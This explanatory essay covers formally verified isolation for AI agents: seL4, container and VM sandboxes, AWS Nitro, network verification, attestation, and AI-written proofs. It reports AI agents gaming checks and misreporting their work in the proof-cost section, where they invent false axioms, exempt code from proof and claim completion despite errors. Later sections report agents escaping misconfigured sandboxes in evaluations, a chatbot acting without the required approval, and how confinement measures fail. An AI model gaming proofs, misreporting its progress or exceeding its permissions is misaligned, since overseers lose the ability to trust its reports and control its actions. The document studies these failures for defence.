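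The monitor can't prevent any of this by itself. The operating system keeps programs out of one another's memory, the hypervisor does the same for virtual machines, and the network determines which machines can exchange data. All three depend on the hardware. Ideally, a proof about each layer would establish what the layer above it assumes.

### What the seL4 proofs establish

The seL4 kernel comes closest to a verified operating system. It is a microkernel, which does only the minimum, such as managing memory and passing messages. File systems and most device drivers run on top of it as ordinary programs, so the kernel's proofs don't cover them. A program needs a capability token to use a region of memory or contact another program.

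The team finished the first proof, of functional correctness, in July 2009. It is a refinement proof, like the one for PocketFlow, and shows that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. This rules out buffer overflows and several other common kinds of bug. It doesn't show that the specification keeps programs apart, which the security proofs address.

Integrity means that a program can't change data without authorisation. Let $W(p)$ be the set of memory locations that program $p$ may change, given its tokens. In simplified form, whenever $p$ runs and takes the system from state $s$ to state $s'$,

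$$s'(x) = s(x) \quad \text{for every location } x \notin W(p)$$

If *spent* lies outside $W(\text{assistant})$, the assistant cannot change it, even through requests to the kernel. The theorem assumes that the owner has distributed the tokens correctly. For some configurations, a verified start-up program can distribute them from a written description.

Confidentiality is a form of noninterference. The owner can let program A send information to B, and B to C, while forbidding A from sending anything to C directly. Refinement alone doesn't preserve noninterference. If a specification lets the kernel return either of two values, the code could return one or the other depending on a secret and still satisfy the specification. The team therefore had to remove such choices from the specification before extending the proof to the code.

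The confidentiality proof applies under narrower conditions than the integrity proof. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that the proof holds between "domains", groups of programs that the kernel schedules separately, so it doesn't cover two agents in the same domain. As presented by NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre then behind seL4, the proof also required the owner to disable direct memory access by devices and the delivery of device interrupts. Without interrupts, a program would have to keep checking whether a network message had arrived.

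The last step concerns the compiler, which turns C into the machine code that the processor runs. An automatic tool proves that the compiled kernel behaves as the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced this result for RISC-V, the first 64-bit architecture to have it.

### What seL4 assumes

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains in the trusted computing base:

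- about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, which handle entry to the kernel and direct control of the hardware
- about 1,200 lines of start-up code
- the hardware, including the correct management of caches and of the processor's store of recent address translations
- devices that can write to memory without going through the processor, which must be absent or well behaved
- for confidentiality only, the claim that the formal model includes every channel through which information can flow

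The Foundation acknowledges that the last assumption is false because the model omits timing channels. It also identifies a weaker part of the argument about virtual memory, the mechanism that separates programs' memory. The team proved a list of conditions under which the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally, but did not machine-check that the list is complete.

The assumption about devices matters a great deal for AI because graphics processors and fast network cards normally read and write memory directly. A hardware unit called an IOMMU can restrict them, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* notes that none of the verified configurations takes it into account.

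Each proof also applies only to particular processors and settings. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports two additions in 2026, the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm and functional correctness for a real-time version on RISC-V. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the compiler result for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V. Together, these pages give the following picture:

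| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, standard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with virtual machines | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except an optimised path for common messages | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD | Yes, except an optimised path for common messages | No | No |

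The usual multi-core version of the kernel has no such proofs. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap*, work on a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core should finish in the third quarter of 2028. An Intel server with dozens of cores therefore can't use the full set of proofs today.

The seL4 Foundation reports no functional-correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, but it reports small defects in every class of unverified code, which the proofs assume to be correct. For example, its *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a possible crash in cache operations on 32-bit Arm.

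### The sandboxes that agents use

Most AI agents run on Linux, in sandboxes backed by much weaker formal evidence. Moon and Varshney describe common sandboxes, including Docker and Firecracker, as audited in operation but not formally verified.

A container, such as one that Docker creates, is a group of ordinary Linux processes with a restricted view of the machine. The kernel hides other processes and files from them, limits their memory and can refuse some of their system calls (requests to the kernel). But every container shares the host's kernel, so a bug in its tens of millions of lines of source code can break the isolation. Moon and Varshney point to Copy Fail, a recently disclosed Linux flaw that had been present for nearly a decade and could give a program more privileges than it should have.

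Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the agent and the host's Linux kernel. This second kernel handles the agent's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host, which gives the agent less of the host kernel to attack. Google tests gVisor extensively, including with automatically generated inputs, but it has no machine-checked proof of isolation.

AWS's Firecracker gives each workload a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. It relies on KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. AWS engineers have used Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust, to check the Firecracker code that limits how much network and disk capacity a virtual machine can use and the code that reads its device requests. These checks don't cover KVM or the isolation as a whole.

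WebAssembly is a code format in which a program can access only its own block of memory and the functions that its host supplies. It has the strongest formal foundation of the four. In 2018, Conrad Watt formalised the language in Isabelle, proved its type system sound and found errors in the official specification. An engine must still preserve the access limits when it compiles WebAssembly into machine code. Jay Bosamiya and colleagues presented a compiler in 2022 with a machine-checked proof that its output stays in the sandbox, but the widely used engines depend mainly on testing.

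| Sandbox | What separates the agent from the host | Machine-checked evidence | What depends on tests and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Restrictions in the host's Linux kernel | No proof of the isolation | The kernel and its configuration |
| gVisor | A second kernel that handles system calls | No proof of the isolation | The second kernel and its use of the host |
| Firecracker | A virtual machine | Bounded checks of selected parts | KVM and the rest of Firecracker |
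| WebAssembly | Rules of the code format | Soundness of the language, and a research compiler | Most production engines and the functions the host supplies |

The isolation also depends on what the owner exposes, as with PocketFlow's typed actions. If a WebAssembly host supplies a function that runs any Linux command, the agent can use it to act outside the sandbox.

### AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine

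AWS has verified part of a hypervisor that customers already use. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the older Nitro Hypervisor was hard to verify because it combined isolation with scheduling, device drivers and business logic. AWS therefore moved isolation into a small separate component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, but it can't access a customer's memory directly. It must send requests to the engine, which checks each one, so the engine is a reference monitor in Anderson's sense.

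According to *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), the engine isolates virtual machines mainly by controlling their translation tables. When a virtual machine uses a memory address, the processor looks up the corresponding physical address in these tables. If no entry in one machine's tables leads to another's private memory, the first machine can't read or write that memory.

AWS wrote the engine in a restricted subset of Rust and proved properties of it in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Each operation has a specification of what must be true before and after it runs. For example, a virtual processor must already be on to send the engine a request to switch itself on, so the specification requires the engine to return the error "already on" and leave everything else unchanged. The proofs also show that each operation they cover finishes without memory errors or crashes.

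For confidentiality, AWS proved a form of noninterference that allows permitted disclosures. For integrity, it proved that operations on one virtual machine don't affect the private state of another.

AWS's descriptions of the proof's coverage differ. In a December 2025 announcement, Mulligan claimed functional correctness "for all operations". In the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, Chong, Dockins and colleagues list power management, the core operations for managing virtual machines, some utilities, and some of the handling of memory faults and interrupts. They say the proofs will expand to cover PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller. The later, narrower list is the one to rely on. The PCI omission matters for AI because servers usually connect graphics processors through PCI.

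In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. That description is generous, because the proof covers only parts of one component, although that component matters most for isolation. The proof assumes that the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct. seL4's compiler result removes the need to trust seL4's compiler on some processors. None of the four properties that AWS lists guarantees that a virtual machine will keep running. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs.

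The engine separates virtual machines from each other, but it does not separate programs running in the same virtual machine. If the office assistant and its monitor share a virtual machine, the proof does not protect *spent*. The owner can get the benefit of the proof by running them in separate virtual machines, but the assistant's requests then have to reach the monitor over a network.

### Can a packet get from A to B?

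A computer network carries data in packets. Each packet has a header that includes the source and destination addresses and a port number that usually indicates the type of service. Routers and firewalls handle a packet mostly according to its header, so a verifier can treat each device as a function of the header. A firewall returns the header unchanged, or returns nothing if it blocks the packet. A router returns the header and the link to send the packet along, and some devices also rewrite an address. The verifier combines the functions along every path and checks whether any packet can get from A to B.

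Suppose the assistant's address is 10.0.1.5, and the payroll servers have the 256 addresses that begin with 10.0.2. A firewall between them applies the first rule that matches a packet, and drops the packet if neither does:

```
1. allow  from 10.0.1.*  to anywhere    port 443
2. deny   from anywhere  to 10.0.2.*    any port
```

Rule 1 lets the office's agents use secure websites, and the owner wrote rule 2 to protect payroll. When a tester tries to connect to a payroll database on port 5432, the firewall blocks the connection, so it appears to work.

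Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the sets of headers that match the two rules. The firewall lets through everything in $M_1$, and the packets addressed to payroll are exactly those in $M_2$. The packets that reach payroll are therefore $M_1 \cap M_2$, which includes any packet from the assistant to a payroll address on port 443. With 256 destinations and 65,536 possible source ports, the assistant has 16.8 million such headers, and the verifier finds them all as one set. If the owner puts the deny rule first, the firewall lets through only $M_1 \setminus M_2$, and

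$$(M_1 \setminus M_2) \cap M_2 = \varnothing$$

The corrected firewall blocks every packet sent to a payroll address. But suppose a device behind it changes the destination 10.0.3.7 to 10.0.2.9, a payroll server. A packet to 10.0.3.7 on port 443 passes the firewall because it isn't yet addressed to payroll, and the second device then sends it to the payroll server. Checking the firewall alone would miss this route, but a verifier that combines the two devices' functions finds it.

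The address, port and protocol fields of an ordinary header have 104 bits, so there are about $2 \times 10^{31}$ combinations. Peyman Kazemian and colleagues showed in 2012 how to compute with whole sets of headers, and reported that their tool checked reachability between two parts of a network in 13 seconds. AWS's Tiros, which John Backes and colleagues described in 2019, uses logical solvers to run similar checks on customers' cloud networks. These tools analyse a network's configuration at one moment. Their results hold only if the devices behave as modelled, and someone has to repeat the analysis when the configuration changes.

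Even a perfect analysis covers a packet's path only as far as its destination. Suppose the owner proves that the assistant's packets can reach only its eight approved hosts, one of which is a file-sharing service. If the assistant uploads an invoice there and a stranger downloads it, the theorem is still true, because no packet travelled from the assistant to the stranger. The owner could extend the model by assuming that an approved host may pass anything on to anyone it can reach, but the model would then allow information sent to a host on the public internet to go almost anywhere. To prove a useful limit, the owner would need some control over what the host does with the data, and owners rarely have that.

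### When the processor departs from the formal model

All these software proofs depend on the hardware. Suppose *spent* is 300, or 100101100 in binary. If a fault flips the first bit, the number becomes 44. The monitor then allows another 456, which brings the real total to 756. Every instruction in the monitor is still correct, but the proof holds only if a stored number stays the same until the program changes it.

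Servers use error-correcting memory, which repairs most single-bit errors but doesn't detect every fault. Engineers at Google reported in 2021 that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines sometimes produced wrong results without warning. An attacker may also be able to cause faults. Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed in 2014 that a program could flip bits in some memory chips by repeatedly reading nearby locations. An owner therefore can't assume that every fault is random and independent of what the agent does.

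Speculative execution causes a different problem. To save time, a processor guesses which way a program will branch and starts on the work before it knows whether the guess is right. Consider this check:

```
if i < length:
    return table[i]
```

A proof about a program's code can show that it never reads past the end of a table. The processor may still predict that the bounds check will pass and read the forbidden location before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the result, but the read may already have changed the cache, which can reveal the data through a timing channel. Researchers disclosed the first attacks of this kind, Spectre and Meltdown, in 2018.

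Speculation doesn't normally invalidate a proof of functional correctness or integrity, because the processor discards the wrong results before they affect the program's state. A proof of confidentiality, however, holds only in a formal model that omits the cache. Owners partly compensate by how they arrange the hardware. For example, AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a design in which different customers' virtual machines never share the caches closest to the processor core. The Nitro proof doesn't cover this engineering measure.

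### What attestation shows

Even if a company has verified its software, customers need some way to know that a distant machine is running it. Remote attestation provides evidence of this. When the machine starts, a protected chip or part of the processor records a hash of each piece of software before it runs. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip combines the hashes into one value,

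$$m_i = H(m_{i-1}, c_i)$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $c_i$ is the next piece of software and $m_0$ is a fixed starting value. The customer sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the final $m$, using a secret key that its manufacturer has vouched for. The customer checks the signature and compares $m$ with the value for the software they expect. The random number prevents the machine from reusing an old report.

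An attestation signature identifies the software on a machine but can't establish that the software deserves trust, although AWS describes attestation as a way to prove cryptographically that only trusted software is running. If the monitor fails to keep the running total, a machine that runs it will still produce a valid report. Attestation is more useful alongside a proof. If the customer can connect the program's hash to the proof, attestation can show that the machine loaded the same program that someone verified.

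A start-up report also doesn't show what happened after start-up. An attacker who exploits a bug in the running software may leave $m$ unchanged. Settings and data that the chip didn't include in the hash can differ from what the customer expects, such as a payment limit of 5,000 instead of 500. A report from one machine also can't rule out that another machine holds a copy of the bank key.

Attestation is a central part of confidential computing, which uses the processor to protect a program and its data even from the owner of the machine. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing for AI fourth in importance and formal verification ninth. Confidential computing's guarantee depends on the signing key staying secret. In 2025 academic researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys from Intel processors. Anyone with such a key can sign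 a valid report for a machine running different software from what the report describes.

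## What does a proof cost, and has AI made it cheaper?

The seL4 proofs cover fewer than 10,000 lines of C, while the Linux kernel that most agents run on has tens of millions of lines. Nobody has verified Linux, mainly because a proof takes so much work.

### The price of a hand-written proof

According to Trustworthy Systems, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C when the team finished its first proof. The proof covered 7,500 of them and took 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Designing, documenting, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which presents an operating system built on seL4, puts the one-off engineering at about 12 person-years and $350 per line of code, or roughly $3 million in total.

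*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that CompCert, a verified C compiler, has 42,000 lines of Coq (a proof assistant now called Rocq). About 6,000 are the compiler itself, 4,000 define what programs mean, and 32,000 are proof. That is about five lines of proof per line of program, compared with 23 for seL4. The ratio is lower partly because most of CompCert is written in Coq's own language, while seL4's proof has to deal with C's pointers and memory.

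Much of the effort goes into facts that don't appear in the final theorem. The proof that payments never exceed 500 needed one number and a three-step induction. In a real program, several functions might update that number and a list of transfers, with a lock to keep them from interfering. The proof then needs the invariant that the number equals the sum of the list whenever the lock is free, and every function that changes either one must preserve it. If the owner later adds refunds, the invariant changes, and someone has to revisit the proofs of all these functions, even those whose code didn't change.

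A small change to a program can require a large change to its proof. When the seL4 team added a new kind of capability token for replying to messages, repairing the proofs took about a person-year. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had argued against program verification on similar grounds in 1979.

Size makes this worse. Researchers who measured the seL4 proofs found that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, reports that effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof. So if a statement has length $n$, proving it takes effort proportional to $n^2$. Splitting it into $k$ equal parts reduces the total to

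$$k \left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{n^2}{k}$$

Verifying ten small modules would take a tenth of the effort of verifying one large one, provided that each has a simple interface and an underlying layer isolates them from each other. This is a good reason to verify a microkernel first and build small components on top of it, but it doesn't help much with a large program that already exists.

### The vericoding benchmark

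In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could take over the work. In vericoding, a person supplies a formal specification and an AI model writes both the program and the proof. One task is to write a function that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires the output to contain only zeros and ones and to represent the correct sum.

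The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. After quality checks, and leaving out a large set of weak Lean specifications that the researchers scored separately, the main results were:

| Language | Tasks | Solved by at least one of nine AI models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
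| Verus | 2,166 | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 2,361 | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The paper's headline figures are in the third column, and no single model achieved them. Dafny is easiest partly because its integers have no size limit, whereas a Verus proof also has to rule out overflow. Lean requires the model to spell out more of the argument. For most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the error messages between attempts.

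Most solutions needed fewer than 100 lines. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. In those cases, the models had correctly solved a different task from the one people had intended.

Later results depend heavily on how much of the work the AI model has to do. In DafnyBench, the model is given a program and its specification and only has to add the missing hints that let the verifier finish. The best score was 68 per cent in 2024 and 89 per cent in 2025, and *AxDafny* (2026) reached 92.7 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94 per cent of 849 proof tasks from Rust systems, at an average of 15 minutes and $13.65 each.

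But *AlgoVeri* (2026), which tests models on writing verified versions of classical algorithms, found that GPT-5.3 Codex solved only 43 per cent in Dafny and 12 per cent in each of Verus and Lean. The paper appeared in February and stronger models have come out since, so its low scores are probably out of date.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) tried AI on seL4 itself. Its system proved theorems whose existing proofs make up 36 per cent of the lines in the test. The paper also estimates that AI could save 71 per cent of human effort. It gets this figure by giving the system the opening lines of a finished human proof, whereas someone starting a new proof doesn't know whether their opening lines are right.

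### Proofs of real software

In 2026 AI agents also verified programs that people had written for other purposes. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) worked on curve25519-dalek, a library that the messaging app Signal uses. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) instead had agents write new security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for verification.

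| Software | Result | Recorded cost | What people supplied | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 (6,657 lines of C and assembly) | 1.6 million lines of Rocq | 102 days, under $3,000 in AI subscriptions, and rented machines | The overall plan, key abstractions and 6,058 prompts | Rocq |
| curve25519-dalek | 196 proof functions, plus the internal specifications | 11.4 hours and $467 | The library's outer contracts, trusted facts and the order of work | Verus |
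| SPARK security software (about 76,000 lines) | About 44,000 proved conditions | 16 hours of supervision and €150 for three of the modules | Direction and review, but no code or proofs | GNATprove |

The xv6 result is the most impressive. The kernel runs on several cores, handles interrupts and lets devices write directly to memory, all of which seL4's proofs exclude or restrict. The proof covers the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. Two people worked on it for 102 days, which is at most about one person-year. The work also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs.

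The theorem covers unverified programs in xv6's sandbox. Such a program can print anything on the console, but it can't modify a file unless it inherits access to that file. If the office assistant ran there, it couldn't reset *spent* in a file that belonged to the monitor. However, Kaashoek and Zeldovich haven't proved noninterference, so another program's secrets might still leak to the assistant.

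Proof repair also took little effort. The researchers moved 26 times to a new version of xv6, and each time memory addresses shifted throughout the compiled program. The median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the longest took 12 hours. These figures aren't directly comparable with seL4's person-year, which went into a new feature, because most of these repairs were mechanical.

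Sun and colleagues compare the 11.4 hours their verification took with the five months that three people spent verifying the same library. They acknowledge that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since they started timing after people had written the contracts and arranged the tasks. People had also already proved the library correct, so a proof was known to exist. The system's safeguards still mattered, because a run of the same AI model without them cost $1,117 and the model reported that it had finished while seven errors remained.

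Philipp's claim that AI made verification 20 to 40 times cheaper is based on one module, which took about six hours of supervision. A junior developer had needed six weeks for something comparable. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. For most of the software, the proofs show only that it won't fail through errors such as overflow or reading outside an array, not that it computes the right answer.

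### Why the proof's author doesn't matter

A proof assistant accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. For instance, it accepts "B" if "A" and "A implies B" are earlier steps. The check is the same whoever wrote the steps, so a confused or dishonest AI model can waste time but can't get an invalid step past a correct checker. Checking a proof also takes far less time than finding one. The xv6 agents ran for more than 2,000 hours, while a 24-core machine rebuilds and checks everything in 81 minutes.

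In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who also worked on the vericoding benchmark, says a checker for the proof language Metamath fits in 350 lines of Python. That is short enough for a person to read before trusting it. The case for trust is weaker for Dafny, Verus and GNATprove, which translate programs into formulas and rely on large SMT solvers, because their users normally have to trust both the translation and the solver.

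Even with a small checker, someone has to read the specification. For xv6's main theorem, that person must read 4,627 lines of definitions and a 21,000-line description of the processor, instead of 1.6 million lines of proof. At one point the theorem about crashes assumed that every restart restored the disk to its original contents. The theorem was true but did not cover data saved before a crash. An agent had noted the problem in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was complete.

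Philipp's agents made a simpler mistake in their code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The code combined two values in the wrong order when it derived encryption keys. Every proof passed because none covered the order. The error appeared when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation.

Agents can also add axioms, which a checker accepts without proof. An early version of Sun and colleagues' system reported proving 97 per cent of its conditions, but an audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, ten of which were false. Under one of them, any string of bytes was the compressed form of any point on a curve. This would make any two strings equal, and a checker will accept a proof of anything from such a contradiction, including that the office assistant never overspends.

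Rocq can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, so a program can detect new ones. Sun and colleagues now reject any round of work that adds an axiom. Their earlier system forbade new axioms only in the prompt, and the agent ignored the instruction. It never got around the ban on changing the specification, the only rule that a program enforced. Philipp's agents similarly told the verifier to assume facts they couldn't prove. After he banned this, they marked parts of the code as exempt from proof.

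The checker can have bugs. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. An agent that tries thousands of variations until one passes may be more likely than a person to hit such a bug by accident. Using two checkers reduces the risk. An agent has translated the xv6 proofs into Lean, so a false theorem would now have to get past both checkers. The translation also exposed an error in the tool that converts the processor's description into Lean. That error would have made the new proofs describe the wrong machine.

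### Is writing specifications now the hard part?

Tegmark expects people to write specifications while AI produces the programs and proofs. If he is right, cost would no longer restrict verification to a few small, stable components. Hypervisors, networks and the software that confines agents could have proofs, and agents could repair those proofs after each update. The xv6 result supports this view because that kernel was not designed for verification.

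A kernel of 20 million lines is about 3,000 times as long as xv6. If costs and labor grew only in proportion to length, the AI subscriptions would come to roughly $9 million, which a large company could easily afford. But the work would also take about 18 million human prompts, and the two researchers' 102 days would become more than 800 years. More people could share the work and better models will need less guidance, but human attention would still be a much tighter limit than money.

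Most of that attention went into deciding what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that changing specifications took longest, because each change affected many files and problems surfaced one at a time. Several times an agent spent days producing more and more lemmas without getting closer to a proof. Each time, the researchers concluded that they hadn't fully understood the problem themselves and started again with a more precise goal. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports something similar. Agents turned written mathematical proofs into Isabelle for about $140 each, and the human reviewers mostly checked whether the formal statements matched the originals.

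Still, AI can write many of these specifications safely. A large proof contains thousands of internal specifications, which state what each function guarantees to the others. If one is too weak, the proof of the outer theorem fails, so nobody has to trust the internal specifications. Sun and colleagues' agents wrote all the internal specifications for curve25519-dalek, and corrected a false one after finding a counterexample. Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked agents to try proving rough specifications, expecting the proofs to fail, because they could see from the failures what was missing.

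People therefore mainly need to check the outermost statement and the definitions it uses. How hard that is depends on the property. A complete specification of a web browser would be enormous, and few people could tell whether it was right. A limit on what an AI system can do may be much shorter, such as "total payments never exceed 500" or "every packet leaves through the gateway". Easier proof-writing should therefore help more with confining AI systems than with proving that large programs do everything their users want. Even these short statements need definitions of "payment" and "packet" that match what the bank and the network do.

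## How do proved systems still fail?

The proof of the office assistant's payment limit is about *spent*, the total that the monitor records. The owner cares about how much money leaves the bank account. Suppose the programmer allows negative amounts, so that refunds reduce the total, but the bank ignores any request to pay a negative amount. Two requests are enough to break the limit:

| Request | Monitor's total afterwards | Money that has left the account |
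|---|---|---|
| $\text{pay}(-400)$ | −400 | 0 |
| $\text{pay}(900)$ | 500 | 900 |

The monitor allows both requests because neither takes its recorded total above 500. The invariant $\text{spent} \le 500$ holds throughout, and its proof is valid. The specification is wrong because it limits only the recorded total. The owner also needs $m \le \text{spent}$, where $m$ is the amount that has left the account, and the first request makes that false.

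Requiring every amount to be zero or more fixes this problem, but the proof also assumes that the bank carries out each request once, and the limit can still fail if that is false. If the network delivers a request for 300 twice and the bank pays both times, 600 leaves the account while the monitor records 300.

The deployed system may also differ from the verified one. For example, a new version of the assistant might send payments straight to the bank, bypassing the verified monitor.

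These categories overlap. One could also describe the negative payment as a false assumption about how the bank treats refunds. The distinction is still useful because the categories need different checks. Testing the bank could reveal that it pays duplicates, which rereading the specification would not, but neither check would reveal that nobody installed the monitor.

### Bugs in verified software

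Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar each keep copies of data on several servers, which must stay consistent even when machines crash or messages go missing. The researchers read the code, wrote test cases and built a tool that disrupts the network and the disk. They found 16 bugs:

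| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A check that could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool that could accept incorrect programs |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server that applied the same update twice |

None of the bugs was in the protocols the servers use to coordinate, which are notoriously hard to get right. The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied.

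Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the network or the disk. Chapar's servers depended on a reliable network but sent messages by a method that can duplicate or lose them. A duplicated message could make a server reapply an old update over a newer one. Verdi deleted its old saved copy of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Nine of the 11 bugs could make a server crash or hang.

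One crash happened inside code generated from Verdi's verified source. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that listed the missing requests ran out of memory for its nested calls. The proof didn't cover how much of that memory the function would need.

The specification bugs caused no wrong results in the existing systems, but they would have let faulty versions pass verification. IronFleet's code recognises repeated requests and carries each one out only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification didn't require the feature. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and that their definition of the guarantee didn't include handling repeats. Someone building a payment service on IronFleet could easily have assumed that the guarantee covered repeated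 requests.

The study covers only three prototypes, so its counts are weak evidence of how common such bugs are elsewhere. It does suggest looking for them in the interfaces. The faulty interfaces typically had only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of the trusted computing base. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code.

Tests of compilers showed a similar pattern. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled them with different compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, many of them in widely used compilers such as GCC and LLVM. They also tested CompCert, the verified compiler, and found errors in parts that had no proof at the time. In one case, the formal model of the PowerPC processor omitted a 16-bit limit on a number inside an instruction,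 so CompCert produced instructions that the processor doesn't have, which the next program in the chain rejected. They didn't find in CompCert the optimisation errors they had found in every other compiler. After about six years of processor time, they had found no case in which its newest version silently produced wrong code.

### When the protection isn't running

Programmers often write the working code separately from the proved design, as with Cedar. *Finding bugs in raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, warns that such code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions.

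Correct code gives no protection if it doesn't run. GitLab, a software development platform, confines the AI agents that work on its users' projects with a sandbox, which checks each network request against a list of approved domains and restricts which files the agent can use. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the sandbox starts only if its software is installed on the machine image and the job has the necessary operating-system privileges. Otherwise, by default, the log shows a warning and the agent runs without the sandbox. The network rules then don't apply, so the agent can reach anything the underlying machine can reach.

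Suppose someone had proved the sandbox perfect. The theorem would have the form

$$\text{sandbox active} \implies \text{only approved domains}$$

When the sandbox is inactive, this statement is still true but does not limit the agent. The owner also needs to know that no agent starts without the sandbox. In version 19.6, GitLab added an option that makes the job fail if the sandbox is unavailable.

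The option looks for the sandbox's start command, but a project that supplies its own machine image or setup script decides what that command runs. GitLab therefore warns that the option can't guarantee isolation in such projects, and suggests limiting outgoing traffic with a firewall where the jobs run, which works whether or not the sandbox starts.

In 2026, incomplete or misconfigured isolation let AI agents reach outside systems during evaluations and training at OpenAI, first in the Hugging Face incident and again in September (Business Today, *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). Anthropic disclosed similar cases from its own evaluations. These cases broke the assumption of complete mediation, which is that every access attempt is checked.

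OpenAI responded partly by limiting what its agents could reach. It tightened network restrictions, reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

### Who writes the permissions?

An office assistant's owner can study a payment policy for a week, but most people who use agents will set permissions in the middle of other work. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users decide what an agent may do. They looked for three qualities: little effort for the user, a policy with a formal basis, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. Each quality was present in roughly half of the systems, but no system fully achieved all three.

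Eleven of the 21 systems base their policies on formal methods, but none has a proof that its enforcement code applies the policy correctly. (The review doesn't include *Agenra*, whose core does have such proofs.) Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most asked the user to approve actions one at a time, and the main alternative was an AI reviewer that the user had little control over. In the Claude chatbot, a tool set to "Needs approval" created a draft email without asking. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way within the Claude Cowork app to revoke its access to a folder. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. These products change quickly and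 their code is closed, so the observations may already be out of date.

Asking the owner to approve every action doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose someone proves that the assistant never makes a payment without the owner's approval. If the owner approves every request without reading it, the theorem still holds, but the assistant can pay anyone. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research showing that people who face too many prompts tend to ignore warnings or grant too much access. A 2012 study of Android phones by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17 per cent of participants paid attention to the permissions shown when they installed an app. Only 3 per cent of online survey respondents could correctly answer all the questions about what permissions meant. Phone users mostly see such a screen once per app, whereas an agent may ask for approval dozens of times a day.

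Broad permissions reduce the number of approval prompts, but they give the agent rights it may never need. When GitLab announced plans for tool-by-tool rules, an agent approved for a project could use any of its tools, including destructive ones. The new rules let owners allow a tool, require approval for it or block it. GitLab's sandbox also has a setting that adds more than 100 recommended domains to the approved list. GitLab warns that an agent could use these domains to send data out.

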